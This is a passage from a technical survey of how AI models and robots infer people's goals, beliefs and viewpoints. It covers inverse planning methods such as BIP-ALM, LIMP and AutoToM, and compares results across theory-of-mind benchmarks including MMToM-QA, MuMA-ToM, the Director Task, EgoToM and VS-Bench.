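BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 scored 76.7% overall and 72.0% on those container questions. Its models were much smaller than GPT-4V, so the structure of the inference must account for much of the difference. However, its models were also trained on behaviour from the same simulator, though not on example questions. With video alone, BIP-ALM scored only 61.2%, partly because it can't infer what the video doesn't show. It also can't predict where a path will lead, which matters when the person could be heading for something on the far side of the room.

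### LIMP: two people who may help or hinder each other

Goals are harder to infer when two people interact. Suppose David puts a book on a desk and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. She may be helping him if she thinks he wants it there, or hindering him if she thinks he wants it on the desk. An observer who sees only the book move can't tell which. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around such cases, with 225 simulated interactions between two people and 900 three-option questions. The questions ask about a person's belief about the world, their social goal (helping, hindering or acting independently), or their belief about the other person's goal. Each question or answer option states some of these as given and asks about the rest, so that the answer can be inferred.

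The benchmark also splits the evidence between video and text. In some cases, the video shows the actions and the text gives a conversation. In others, each covers a different half of the event, so neither is enough alone.

Shi and colleagues' method, LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning), extends the calculation in two ways. A hypothesis H now has three parts: what person i believes about the world, their social goal, and what they think person j wants. And the likelihood covers what person i says as well as what they do:

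P(H | everything observed) ∝ P(H) × Πₜ π(aᵢᵗ | history, s₀, H) × Πₜ π(uᵢᵗ | history, s₀, H)

Here aᵢᵗ is person i's action at step t, uᵢᵗ is their utterance at that step, and s₀ is the initial state. The history includes both people's past actions and words. If person i has just put a potato in the fridge and wants to hinder j, who is looking for one, i is unlikely to tell j that it is in the fridge. If i does tell j, the hypothesis that i wants to hinder j loses most of its probability.

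LIMP needs no fine-tuning because it uses natural language throughout, instead of the symbols BIP-ALM uses. Gemini 1.5 Pro extracted the actions and utterances from the video. GPT-4o then merged these with the text, wrote out the hypotheses and estimated the likelihoods. Both models date from 2024.

LIMP scored 76.6%, compared with 93.5% for people and 56.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the plain multimodal models. GPT-4o scored 50.6% when it answered directly from video frames and text. BIP-ALM scored 33.9%, no better than guessing, because it can't represent one person's view of another's goal. Most of LIMP's errors were on questions about social goals, where it scored 67.7%, and beliefs about the other person's goal, where it scored 68.7%. It scored 93.4% on beliefs about the world.

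Shi and colleagues also tested whether better perception alone would be enough. When they gave GPT-4o the correct list of actions, it still scored only 53.2%, and LIMP without the inverse planning step scored 55.3%. So most of the gain came from asking the model for likelihoods instead of an answer. Their explanation is that it is easier for a language model to write what a liar would say than to recognise that someone is lying, and inverse planning requires only the easier task.

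### AutoToM: choosing what to model

BIP-ALM and LIMP both need researchers to decide in advance which mental states matter. That works for a benchmark about people looking for things at home, but a general-purpose robot would need to decide for itself. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this decision. Given a question, the system uses a language model to identify what it must infer and to list the observed states, actions and utterances in order. The language model then proposes a small set of hidden variables, such as a goal or a belief, at first for the last step only.

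For each variable, the language model suggests a few possible values, and the system discards the implausible ones. The language model then estimates each conditional probability separately. To infer a belief, for example, it estimates how likely the person was to see something in that state, to form the belief after seeing it, and to act as they did given that belief and a goal. The system multiplies these probabilities and sums over the variables that aren't part of the question.

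It then checks whether the result is good enough. For a model M and a question q, the utility is:

U(M, q) = −H(P(q | X)) − α|M|

X is the observed evidence, and H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is. |M| is the number of hidden variables, and α, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.02, sets the penalty for complexity. If the utility is at least −0.693, the system answers. Otherwise, it tries adding each missing variable and keeps the one that raises the utility most. When no variable helps enough, it includes the previous time step and starts again.

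In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she begins arranging a bouquet with them. The system must judge whether she thinks they are fresh. Its first model includes only what she saw and what she believes, and gives a probability of 0.50 that she does. The model's utility is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just below the threshold. The system then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Nobody with that goal would use roses they knew to be damaged, so the probability that she thinks they are fresh rises to 0.97 and the utility to −0.195.

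In another example, Mark is searching for a salmon and has taken 23 actions. The last action alone, preparing to open the microwave, gives a probability of 0.998 that he thinks the salmon is inside, so the system ignores the other 22.

The threshold is lenient, however. The number 0.693 is the entropy of a fair coin toss, so when a question has two options, the system can stop when one is only moderately more likely than the other. With three hidden variables, it stops once the most likely option reaches about 67%. In the kitchen, if the robot had to choose only between coffee and tea, seeing the left cupboard opened would be enough to put the probability of coffee at 69%. AutoToM would stop there, although including the walk to the cupboard would have raised the probability to 94%. The utility also rises with certainty whether or not the answer is right, so a model that leaves out a false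 belief can score very well and still be wrong.

Even so, choosing variables automatically reduced accuracy only slightly. Over five benchmarks, AutoToM with GPT-4o averaged 80.9%, compared with 82.7% when the researchers specified the variables and 63.4% for GPT-4o without the method. Its average fell to 68.7% when it always used only the last step. On MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, it received text already produced by the perception steps of the earlier methods instead of processing the video itself. In the published version, Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM also outperforms large reasoning models and gives confidence estimates similar to people's.

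### Newer models, and what the benchmarks measure

Two groups tested newer models on both benchmarks, using text only. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suspected that models fail these questions mostly because they lose track of events. In their method, PDDL-MIND, a language model translates the story into a formal planning notation, and an ordinary program works out the state after each action and what each person has seen. The language model then answers from this record. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) used a program to track what each person observes, believes and does, and to reject answers that contradict the record. A language model helped translate the story and check the result.

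| System | Input | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 50% | 33% | |
| People | Video and text | 93.0% | 93.5% | Jin and colleagues; Shi and colleagues |
| GPT-4V | Video and text | 44.0% | | Jin and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Video and text | | 56.4% | Shi and colleagues |
| BIP-ALM | Video and text | 76.7% | 33.9% | Jin and colleagues; Shi and colleagues |
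| LIMP | Video and text | | 76.6% | Shi and colleagues |
| AutoToM, later version, with GPT-4o | Text | 83.0% | 81.4% | Yi and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | Text | 48.7% | 75.7% | Qian and colleagues |
| PDDL-MIND with GPT-4o | Text | 88.3% | 88.8% | Yi and colleagues |
| UserHarness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Text | 98.5% | 95.8% | Qian and colleagues |
| UserHarness rules, no language model | Text | 91.3% | 93.7% | Qian and colleagues |

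Both 2026 papers list BIP-ALM at 56.2% on MMToM-QA, about 20 points below the score in its own paper. The first version of AutoToM scored 75.5% on the same benchmark, so it did not beat BIP-ALM's original result.

Scores for models that answer directly also vary a lot with the prompt. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o scored 44.0% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 61.4% when Yi and colleagues had it reason step by step. GPT-5.4 rose from 48.7% to 63.3% when Qian and colleagues told it to assume each answer in turn and look for contradictions, though the same prompt lowered its score on MuMA-ToM. Inverse planning's lead in the original papers may therefore be partly due to weak prompts for the models it was compared with.

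The last row of the table is for a set of hand-written rules that used no language model and came close to human scores on both benchmarks. Qian and colleagues refined these rules while looking at the test questions, though not the answers, so the rules may exploit regularities in how the questions were generated. They would probably fail in a real kitchen. But their success means that a high score on these benchmarks doesn't require any general understanding of people.

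Keeping track of events does not prevent every error. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of PDDL-MIND's remaining errors with GPT-4o and found that the record of events was correct in 27. In one, Karen opens a microwave containing chips and leaves them there, and the model infers that she was looking for chips. An inverse planner with sensible likelihoods should get this right, because someone looking for chips would have taken them.

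All the results from actual video come from 2023 and 2024 models. The 2026 scores show what newer models can do with a written account of events, which a robot would first have to produce from its camera footage.

### When people don't act rationally

The simulated people in both benchmarks, like the scripted human in HINT-Plan, follow plans that a program generated, which suits a method that assumes people act rationally. To test BIP-ALM on real behaviour, Jin and colleagues had three volunteers steer the simulated person in 40 extra videos, set in flats the models had not seen. They report that the method generalised to these videos. However, a volunteer told to find an item such as a salmon in a simulator still has fewer distractions than someone making breakfast at home.

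An inverse planner can tolerate a person's mistakes if it gives unlikely actions a reasonable probability. Suppose the woman opens the left cupboard and lifts out a stray box of tea that was blocking the coffee. If the planner gives this action a likelihood of 0.01 when she wants coffee and 0.6 when she wants tea, the probability that she wants coffee drops from 94% to 21%. Raising the first likelihood to 0.1 would leave that probability at 72%. However, giving unlikely actions more probability makes the planner learn more slowly from informative ones, so the right setting depends on how erratic the person is. Likelihoods from a language model may help, because the model has learned from text about what people do, including their mistakes. But Jin and colleagues found that their language models sometimes gave poor likelihoods because they failed at planning.

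People seem to infer goals by assuming that others act sensibly. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) modelled a team in a grid world in which one agent could give another instructions about their shared plan. GPT-3 estimated how likely each instruction was under a given plan, and their model combined these estimates with the likelihoods of the team's actions. The model's inferences about the team's goal correlated with human observers' judgements at R = 0.96.

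That figure measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about the goal. The grid world was also far simpler than a kitchen, and a high correlation means only that the probabilities rise and fall together, not that they are equal. Still, the result suggests that people make a similar rationality assumption, at least in simple settings.

The same study found that inference was faster and more certain with instructions than with actions alone. In the kitchen example, the probability that the woman wants coffee is 54% after she takes a mug. Suppose she then asks the robot to pass her a filter paper. If the likelihood of that request is 0.1 when she wants coffee and 0.005 otherwise, the probability rises to 96%, slightly higher than when she instead walked to the cupboard and opened it. The calculation treats her request as another action that she chose because of her goal. A partner who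 can ask or be told about the goal therefore needs to infer much less, provided that nobody is lying.

### Goals that are missing from the list

Like IntentVLM, an inverse planner can't identify a goal that isn't on its list. If the woman wants cocoa, which is also in the left cupboard, the robot will still give coffee a probability of 94%. Adding cocoa to the list with a prior of 10% and the same likelihoods as coffee would lower coffee's probability to 78% and give cocoa 17%.

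The robot can sometimes detect that its list of goals is incomplete. For example, if she picks up the mug and walks out into the garden, her behaviour is improbable under all three goals. But this check would fail if she wanted cocoa, because wanting coffee would explain the same actions just as well.

AutoToM reduces the problem by letting a language model suggest hypotheses for each case. Zhang and colleagues report that the model sometimes suggests irrelevant hypotheses, and that its likelihoods become unreliable when several hypotheses are similar, such as coffee and cocoa. Neither MMToM-QA nor MuMA-ToM properly tests whether a model can suggest the correct goal, since the answer options already contain it.

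### Perception errors and the cost of calculation

An inverse planner can only explain the actions it receives. If the vision system reports that the woman opened the right cupboard when she opened the left, the robot's probability for coffee falls from 94% to 9%, the same drop as when she was wrong about where the coffee was. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro often failed to recognise small or partly hidden objects and produced descriptions such as "grabs some object". GPT-4o could often work out the object from the accompanying text, which raised the action list's accuracy from 54.4% to 86.6%.

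That repair works for missing details but not for invented ones. When someone only opened and closed a fridge, the vision model sometimes reported that they had taken something out, and nothing in the text gave reason to doubt it. Errors can also enter when a system translates text into symbols. In one PDDL-MIND failure, the language model classified a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of a container. The program then rejected the action of opening it, and the final record didn't show that the person had looked inside any cabinets.

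A better design would carry uncertainty about what happened into the inference about goals. If the robot assigns a 90% probability to the woman having opened the left cupboard and 10% to the right one, it can weight the two calculations by those probabilities, which gives coffee about 87%. BIP-ALM and LIMP instead choose a single account of events before weighing the goals.

Carrying more possibilities forward would require more computation, which is already a problem. AutoToM made about 31 language model calls per question on MMToM-QA and 35 on MuMA-ToM. When it had to consider every time step on MMToM-QA, it needed 117. If each call took one second and the calls ran one after another, even 31 would take half a minute, and the woman might have the coffee in her mug by then.

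PDDL-MIND and BIP-ALM need less computation than AutoToM. PDDL-MIND makes only three model calls per question because an ordinary program handles most of the processing, and BIP-ALM's models are small enough that they could in principle run on the robot itself. But both methods require researchers to specify in advance what kinds of actions and beliefs can occur, which AutoToM's extra calls were meant to avoid.

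## Working out what the other agent sees and believes

An inverse planner needs information about what its partner believes. The kitchen example has so far included this information, but a real robot has to infer it, starting with what the woman has and hasn't seen.

Suppose a woman leaves her mug on the windowsill and goes to answer the door. While she is out, her flatmate moves the mug to the table and leaves a watering can on the windowsill. The woman comes back and walks to the window. A camera would record the same walk whether or not she had seen her flatmate do this. If she had seen it, the walk would suggest that she wants to water the plants. Since she was out of the room, she is more likely to be fetching her mug, and a robot could help by telling her it is on the table.

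### Line of sight, appearance and belief

Psychologists divide visual perspective-taking into two levels. Level 1 is working out what another person can see. If a cereal box stands between the woman and the sugar, she can't see the sugar, and the robot can establish this by checking whether anything blocks her line of sight. Level 2 is working out how things look from her position, which requires the robot to rotate the scene to match her viewpoint. If she stands opposite the robot, a 6 on the table between them looks like a 9 to her, and the cupboard on the robot's left is on her right.

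Tracking a false belief requires remembering who saw what. A woman who put milk in the fridge knows it is there, even though she can't see it behind the closed door. If her mug is moved from the windowsill to the table without her seeing, she will think it is still on the windowsill until she looks at the table, even if she could see the table from the doorway. *ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) describes the best-known test of this ability, the Sally–Anne test. Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, and Anne moves it. The observer has to understand that Sally still believes it is where she left it.

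A model can pass the Sally–Anne test from a written story without working out who can see what from where they stand, and it can check lines of sight without remembering who left the room. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence that the model can do the other.

### High scores on intentions, low scores on viewpoints

*Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 VLMs from 2024 or earlier on two sets of questions. IntentBench has 100 questions about what people intend, mostly in ambiguous social scenes, and guessing would score 25%. PerspectBench has 241 questions based on Piaget's three-mountain task, in which a child has to pick the photograph that shows a model landscape as someone else sees it. PerspectBench uses three or four cans instead of the mountains and a doll instead of the other person, and guessing would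 score 29%.

Every model beat chance on IntentBench, where GPT-4o came close to human accuracy, but none did on PerspectBench. Larger models tended to do better on intentions but not on viewpoints, and models' scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

Gao and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways of understanding other people. One is simulation, in which an observer builds an internal model of the scene and works out what it is like from the other person's position. The other is applying general knowledge about which situations and actions go with which aims. They conclude that VLMs infer intentions in the second way. In people, they note, level-2 perspective-taking develops well before a full understanding of intentions, so a system that has only the later ability has probably acquired it differently.

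If they are right, models should do worse at inferring intentions when nothing in the scene is familiar. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested this by asking nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, to describe silent animations of triangles. In some, one triangle coaxed, mocked or deceived another. The models' descriptions averaged 2.31 on a 0-to-5 scale of how much intention they attributed to the triangles, compared with 4.3 for typical adults in an earlier study. Running the clips backwards hardly changed the average for the four models tested that way, although coaxing in reverse should look like something else. This fits the idea that models rely on familiar associations. But the models received each clip as 16 stills in one picture, which loses much of the motion, and language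 models scored their descriptions, whereas people had scored the adults'.

### Is it the viewpoint or the geometry?

Besides testing different abilities, IntentBench uses everyday scenes, which are common in training data, while PerspectBench uses dolls and cans. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and also that the models might have misread the pictures. They argue, however, that a model that couldn't make out the cans would guess and score near chance, whereas these models scored well below it. They think the models choose their own view, as children who fail the mountain task do. In *Seeing Through Their Eyes*, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2024) found something similar with 12 models. Accuracy dropped when a question required another viewpoint, and skill at detecting objects was a poor predictor of skill at perspective-taking.

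*Do Vision Language Models infer human intention without visual perspective-taking?* tests 61 models on the Omni-Perspective benchmark, which has more than 2,200 items and uses each real-world image to ask about three abilities. The models' results followed the order in which these abilities are thought to build on one another in people, except on level-2 perspective-taking. Unfamiliar laboratory pictures therefore can't be the whole explanation. But questions about the same image can still differ in difficulty. For example, saying what is on a man's left requires geometry, but explaining why he is holding an umbrella doesn't.

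In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the geometry of seeing from another viewpoint. Their benchmark, FlipSet, shows a card with a short string such as "81" and a toy monkey on the other side of it. The model has to choose what the monkey sees from four options, including the string as it appears from the camera. Across 103 open models, accuracy averaged 9%, compared with 25% for guessing, and 76% of all answers were the camera's view.

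The researchers then gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same pictures. The models recognised that the monkey's view differed from the camera's 90.4% of the time. When asked only to rotate the string, with no mention of a viewpoint, they scored 26.1%, barely above chance. They scored 10.3% on the full task. Models that were better at rotation were also better at the full task (r = 0.75), but recognising that the views differed had almost no correlation with full-task scores (r = 0.01).

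Wang and colleagues argue that models have both component abilities but can't combine them. Their best example is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which always recognised the difference and scored 50.5% on rotation, but only 33.9% on the full task. However, a score of 50.5% on a four-option test includes lucky guesses. If a model can rotate a share r of the strings and guesses the rest at random, it will score

r + (1 − r)/4

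which gives r = 34% for this model. If it falls back on the camera's view whenever it can't rotate the string, it should score 34% on the full task, almost exactly what it did. The same calculation for InternVL2.5-38B predicts 35%, and it scored 31%. Weak mental rotation may therefore explain most of the failure.

The answer key is also questionable. Wang and colleagues describe the card as standing upright with its print towards the camera, so the monkey behind it should see a blank back. The key gives "pou" for "nod", which is how the word would look from across a table if the card were lying flat. Some models may have given the camera's view because the question made little sense.

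These results support part of what Gao and colleagues claim. Simulating a level-2 viewpoint involves rotating the scene, and most of these models couldn't rotate even a two-digit number. But the models nearly always recognised that the monkey saw something different, so the failure isn't specifically social. A robot could leave the rotation to ordinary geometry software if it knows where the woman is and which way she is facing. The FlipSet and PerspectBench scores come from open models or models from 2024, so they don't show how well the best models of late 2026 do at level 2.

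### What the newest models do with a hidden object

Suppose the woman asks the robot for "the big mug", but the biggest mug is hidden from her behind the cereal box. She probably means the biggest one she can see. Researchers have tested frontier models from 2026 on this kind of level 1 problem with the Director Task, which psychologists developed for adults. A figure called the director stands across a table from the model and asks for something like "the largest block", while a partition hides one block from the director.

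Zhang and colleagues gave their nine models 12 such scenes. The models were right 71.3% of the time when asked which blocks the director could see, but only 12.0% of the time when asked which block to move. Picking one of the three blocks at random would be right 33% of the time. The models chose the hidden block in 77.8% of cases. Gemini 3.0 Pro chose the right block in all 12 scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and the other seven models in none. The researchers retested seven of the models without the partition, and all seven chose the right block every time, so they could compare sizes and follow the instruction.

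In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) report very different results from September and October 2026. They asked about each of 160 scenes five times and allowed the models a medium amount of reasoning. The prompt also stated when the director can and can't see a block. GPT-5.5, which had failed in every scene in the earlier study, chose the right block 92.9% of the time.

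In some prompts, the researchers also first asked which blocks the director could see. The models mostly answered that question correctly, but asking it often made their choice of block worse. The table gives percentages of replies.

| Model | Right block, no first question | Hidden block, no first question | Hidden block, after first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.6 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
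| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90.8 | 3.6 | 91.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.3 | 4.8 | 82.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 91.1 | 6.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36.0 | 37.3 | 78.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | not tested | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 24.9 | 41.8 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 56.0 | 20.8 | 20.4 |

Guo and colleagues think that after the first question, which is about the director's view, a model takes "Which number will you move?" to be about its own view. The written reasoning of Qwen3.8-27B supports this. After the first question, the model took "the largest block" to mean the largest one in its own view in 39% of cases, up from 12%. In its reasoning for 318 of the 334 replies that chose the hidden block, the model treated that block as one the director couldn't see. Changing the request to "Which number does the director want you to move?" reduced choices of the hidden block by 12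 to 76 percentage points in six GPT models.

Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite effect. In their version, asking first what the director could see raised correct choices from 12.0% to 59.3%. The two studies differ in their scenes, labels and wording, and nobody has established which difference matters. A model that scores low on this task may therefore still be able to work out what someone else sees.

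A simple precaution is to tell the robot that a speaker doesn't know about objects they can't see and so isn't referring to them. When Guo and colleagues added a sentence saying this about the director and the blocks, six GPT models and Qwen3.8-27B chose the hidden block in at most 7.9% of replies. Some still got the answer wrong because they took "largest" to mean the block with the largest number painted on it. The assumption can also be wrong. If the woman put the big mug behind the cereal box herself, she may well mean that one, even though she can't see it.

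### From perception to belief to intention

ToM-SSI tests whether a model can infer what an agent will do from what it perceives. It places up to four agents on a grid. Each agent has some pieces of information and can hear only the agents in neighbouring cells. Each situation comes with three questions, about what an agent perceives, what it believes and what it will do next. The 6,000 questions cover agents that help others, obstruct them, or help one and obstruct another.

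One type of situation shows why a mistake about perception matters. Suppose four cooks each know some of the ingredients of a dish. Ann knows about the bread and the salad, and hears her neighbour mention the tomato, so she lacks only the meat. She wants to learn what she is missing and tell others what they are missing. The value to her of approaching another cook k is

U(k) = (pieces she can learn from k) + (pieces she can tell k)

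Carla knows everything except the salad, and Dan knows only the bread and the meat. Approaching Carla is worth 1 + 1 = 2, and approaching Dan is worth 1 + 2 = 3, so Ann should go to Dan. An observer who doesn't realise that Ann heard about the tomato will calculate 2 + 1 = 3 for Carla and 1 + 1 = 2 for Dan, and expect her to go to Carla.

Bortoletto and colleagues tested 15 models from 2023 to 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o4-mini. On the main score, a model gets credit for a situation only if it answers all three questions correctly. Guessing would give 50% on the perception question alone and far less on all three. People scored 73–85%, depending on the task, while the models mostly scored below 30%.

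Accuracy fell when models had to answer both the perception and belief questions correctly, rather than perception alone, and fell again when they had to answer all three. Some of that fall is automatic, because requiring another correct answer can never raise a score, but people's scores fell much less. The stronger models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, were limited mainly by the perception question, which they often got wrong. GPT-4o did much better when the researchers described the grid in text, especially on perception, so much of its problem was in reading the image. The small Qwen2-VL-7B, however, did better with images than with text.

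### Beliefs in first-person video

EgoToM uses real first-person video, so it is closer to a robot's situation than a grid that shows exactly who is next to whom. A language model wrote its questions from narrations of the video. There are 351 about goals, 334 about beliefs and 354 about next actions. The beliefs are mostly about the state of a task. For example, someone who checked a lawnmower's oil tank earlier in the clip won't think that the oil is low, and a model has to take that check into account to answer correctly.

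Longer clips didn't help much. Li and colleagues gave each model the same number of frames regardless of clip length, so the frames from longer clips were further apart. People did no better with 30 seconds of video than with five, though only four people took part. The researchers also removed questions that GPT-4-Turbo or Llama 3.1 could reliably answer without the video. This makes the benchmark a fairer test of vision, but it may lower those models' scores relative to people's.

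Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Only ToM*, tried to improve the scores without retraining the models. Their method, VisionToM, changes the activity of attention heads, the components of a model that determine which parts of the input influence one another. First, the researchers altered the pixels of each video slightly so that the model answered wrongly, and measured how the activity of each head differed between the original and the altered video. The average difference gives a correction, δ_V, that should make the model rely more on what is in the video. Next, they kept the video the same, paired it with right and wrong answers, and trained a small network to predict the change in activity from wrong to right. This gives a second correction, δ_T. When the model answers a new question, the system adds both to the activity h of the heads that best distinguished right from wrong:

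h′ = h + α(δ_V + δ_T)

Here α sets the strength of the correction. The researchers used 30% of the questions to calculate the corrections and the other 70% to test them. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the models had only video as context.

| | Goal | Belief | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| People | 88 | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 83 | 45 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
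| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 46.7 | 40.1 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | 61.5 | 38.9 | 24.0 |
| The same with VisionToM | 74.5 | 45.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| The same with VisionToM | 88.9 | 42.0 | 37.6 |

VisionToM helped both models, while random corrections of the same kind made little difference, but accuracy on beliefs remained about 27 to 30 points below the human score. The visual correction alone raised belief accuracy by 0.3 points in one model and not at all in the other, so nearly all the gain on beliefs came from the correction based on right and wrong answers. That correction may partly reflect how EgoToM's correct options are worded, since the same language model wrote the options used to calculate the correction and the options used to test it. When the models had to write their own answers about beliefs, VisionToM raised the share that were both true and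 informative from 19.2% to 30.8% for LLaVA-Next-Video and from 23.7% to 27.9% for Qwen2.5-VL. This suggests that it does more than help a model pick an option, though most answers still did not meet both criteria.

### Stories that need a picture

That table has no models from 2026, but *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested some on illustrated children's stories. The benchmark adapts a set of tasks that psychologists use with children. It has 591 stories with 1,976 questions, which the model answers in its own words over several turns, so there is no fixed chance level. A story counts as correct only if every answer is right. In 399 stories, the text contains everything the model needs, and in the other 192 the model also needs the pictures. The table for *CoMMET* gives the percentage of stories answered correctly, with pictures provided in every case. The human participants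 answered questions on only a subset of the stories.

| | Beliefs, all facts in the text | All stories that need the pictures | Of these, what someone can see | Of these, intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.4 | 52.0 | 68.8 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.1 | 62.5 | 60.9 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.3 | 57.3 | 53.6 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98.1 | 48.4 | 49.3 | 9.8 |

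Models now have little trouble with false beliefs when a story states who saw what. Even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gets nearly all of these stories right. Both models and people do much worse when they need the pictures, so the overall drop isn't evidence of a weakness specific to models. People outperform models only at judging what someone can see and what they intend, the two abilities that a robot watching its partner would need most.

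One story poses the same problem as the hidden block. A girl asks her father for "the big cookie", but the largest one is on a shelf where he can't see it, so he will pack the medium one. Most models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted that he would pack the largest. When the researchers asked why he packed the medium one, the models' explanation was that the largest might be too big for a snack. This is plausible, but it ignores what the father could see.

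The best models of 2026 can therefore follow beliefs in a written story, and some of them reliably take account of a hidden block in a still picture. Neither test measures whether they can notice from video that someone has missed an event. In the belief stories, the models read that the mother didn't hear her son change his mind. Nobody tells the robot that the woman was at the door when her flatmate moved the mug, so it has to notice that she left, remember it, and connect it to her walk to the window.

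## Predicting the next action in games and in traffic

Next-action prediction is the easiest kind of inference to check, because an observer can see whether the woman walks to the windowsill but not what she believes about her mug. Researchers have tested VLMs on such predictions in games, where the rules limit what a player can do, and in traffic, where a pedestrian either steps into the road or waits.

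### What a right or wrong prediction shows

A prediction can be right because of habit alone. If the woman makes tea at eight every morning, knowing the time is enough to predict that she will fill the kettle. Momentum can also make a prediction right, since someone who is walking now will usually still be walking a second later.

Even an observer who knows the goal can predict the wrong action. Suppose a cook on a grid has to reach a pot two squares to the right and two squares up. Of the six shortest routes, three start with a step to the right and three with a step up. If the cook has no preference among them, the observer will predict the first step correctly only half the time.

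In general, the best score an observer can expect is the average, over all the situations x in a test, of

maxₐ P(a | x)

This is the probability of the most likely action a, given everything the observer can know. It can be well below 100%. In Kuhn poker, a game with a three-card deck, good players sometimes bluff at random. If a player bets on the lowest card one time in three, an observer who knows both the card and the strategy does best by predicting "no bet" every time, which is right 67% of the time.

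A prediction score therefore means little until we compare it with guessing and with simple rules such as "she will carry on as before".

### VS-Bench: ten games

The broadest visual test of this kind comes from Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VS-BENCH*. They tested fifteen VLMs, most of them from the first half of 2025, on ten two-player games. For each game, they collected 400 screenshots to test perception, such as where the pieces are, and 400 situations in which the model had to name the other player's next action. The models also played the games. The researchers scaled the results so that random play scores 0 and a strong reference player scores 100:

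normalised return = 100 × (R − R_random) / (R_reference − R_random)

OpenAI's o3 had the best average on all three measures. It scored 84.9% on perception and 46.6% on prediction, where guessing would score 23.0%. Its return was 31.4, while 26 people who received the same observations averaged 62.7. The people only played the games, so the study has no human score for prediction. The table gives o3's results for each game.

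| Game | What the players do | Perception (%) | Prediction (%) | Guessing (%) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | Build up card stacks together | 79.7 | 61.2 | 8.8 | 55.8 |
| Overcooked | Cook and serve soup together | 69.8 | 40.5 | 16.7 | 15.6 |
| Knights Archers Zombies | Fight zombies together | 90.1 | 30.8 | 16.2 | 29.5 |
| Breakthrough | Race pieces across a board | 97.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 | 65.0 |
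| Kuhn poker | Bet on one hidden card each | 99.1 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 61.8 |
| Pong | Hit a ball back and forth | 64.6 | 25.8 | 33.3 | 8.6 |
| Particle environment | Reach a target or block the way | 97.5 | 33.8 | 19.5 | 37.2 |
| Coin Dilemma | Collect their own or each other's coins | 85.5 | 59.2 | 25.4 | −0.4 |
| Monster Hunt | Eat apples alone or hunt together | 80.2 | 57.5 | 29.3 | 24.0 |
| Battle of the Colors | Agree on which block to meet at | 85.4 | 61.5 | 26.5 | 16.7 |

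The prediction scores are hard to compare across games because the moves came from very different players. The models had to predict people in Overcooked and a program that searches several moves ahead in Breakthrough. The players in the last three games were simple scripts, such as one that always goes for the nearest coin, so a model could do well there by picking up a repeated pattern.

Models that read the screen well did not always predict moves well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest perception score in Pong, 86.5%, but predicted only 24.5% of the moves, which is worse than guessing. QVQ-Max had the lowest perception score in that game but predicted 37.8%. In Breakthrough, Gemini identified 98.5% of the squares and predicted 26.8% of the moves. That is far above the 4.2% expected from guessing, but several moves are often reasonable in a board game, so nobody knows how much higher a good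 observer could score.

### Reading a teammate in Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi and Overcooked come closest to the situation of a robot with a partner, because the players share a reward and depend on each other. The next table gives some models' scores in these two games.

| Model | Hanabi: perception | Hanabi: prediction | Hanabi: return | Overcooked: perception | Overcooked: prediction | Overcooked: return |
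|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 40.5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.9 | 51.2 | 32.9 | 54.5 | 22.0 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 73.0 | 39.0 | 6.7 | 62.8 | 26.0 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 75.9 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 42.2 | 32.8 | 56.7 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 62.0 | 27.0 | −0.5 |
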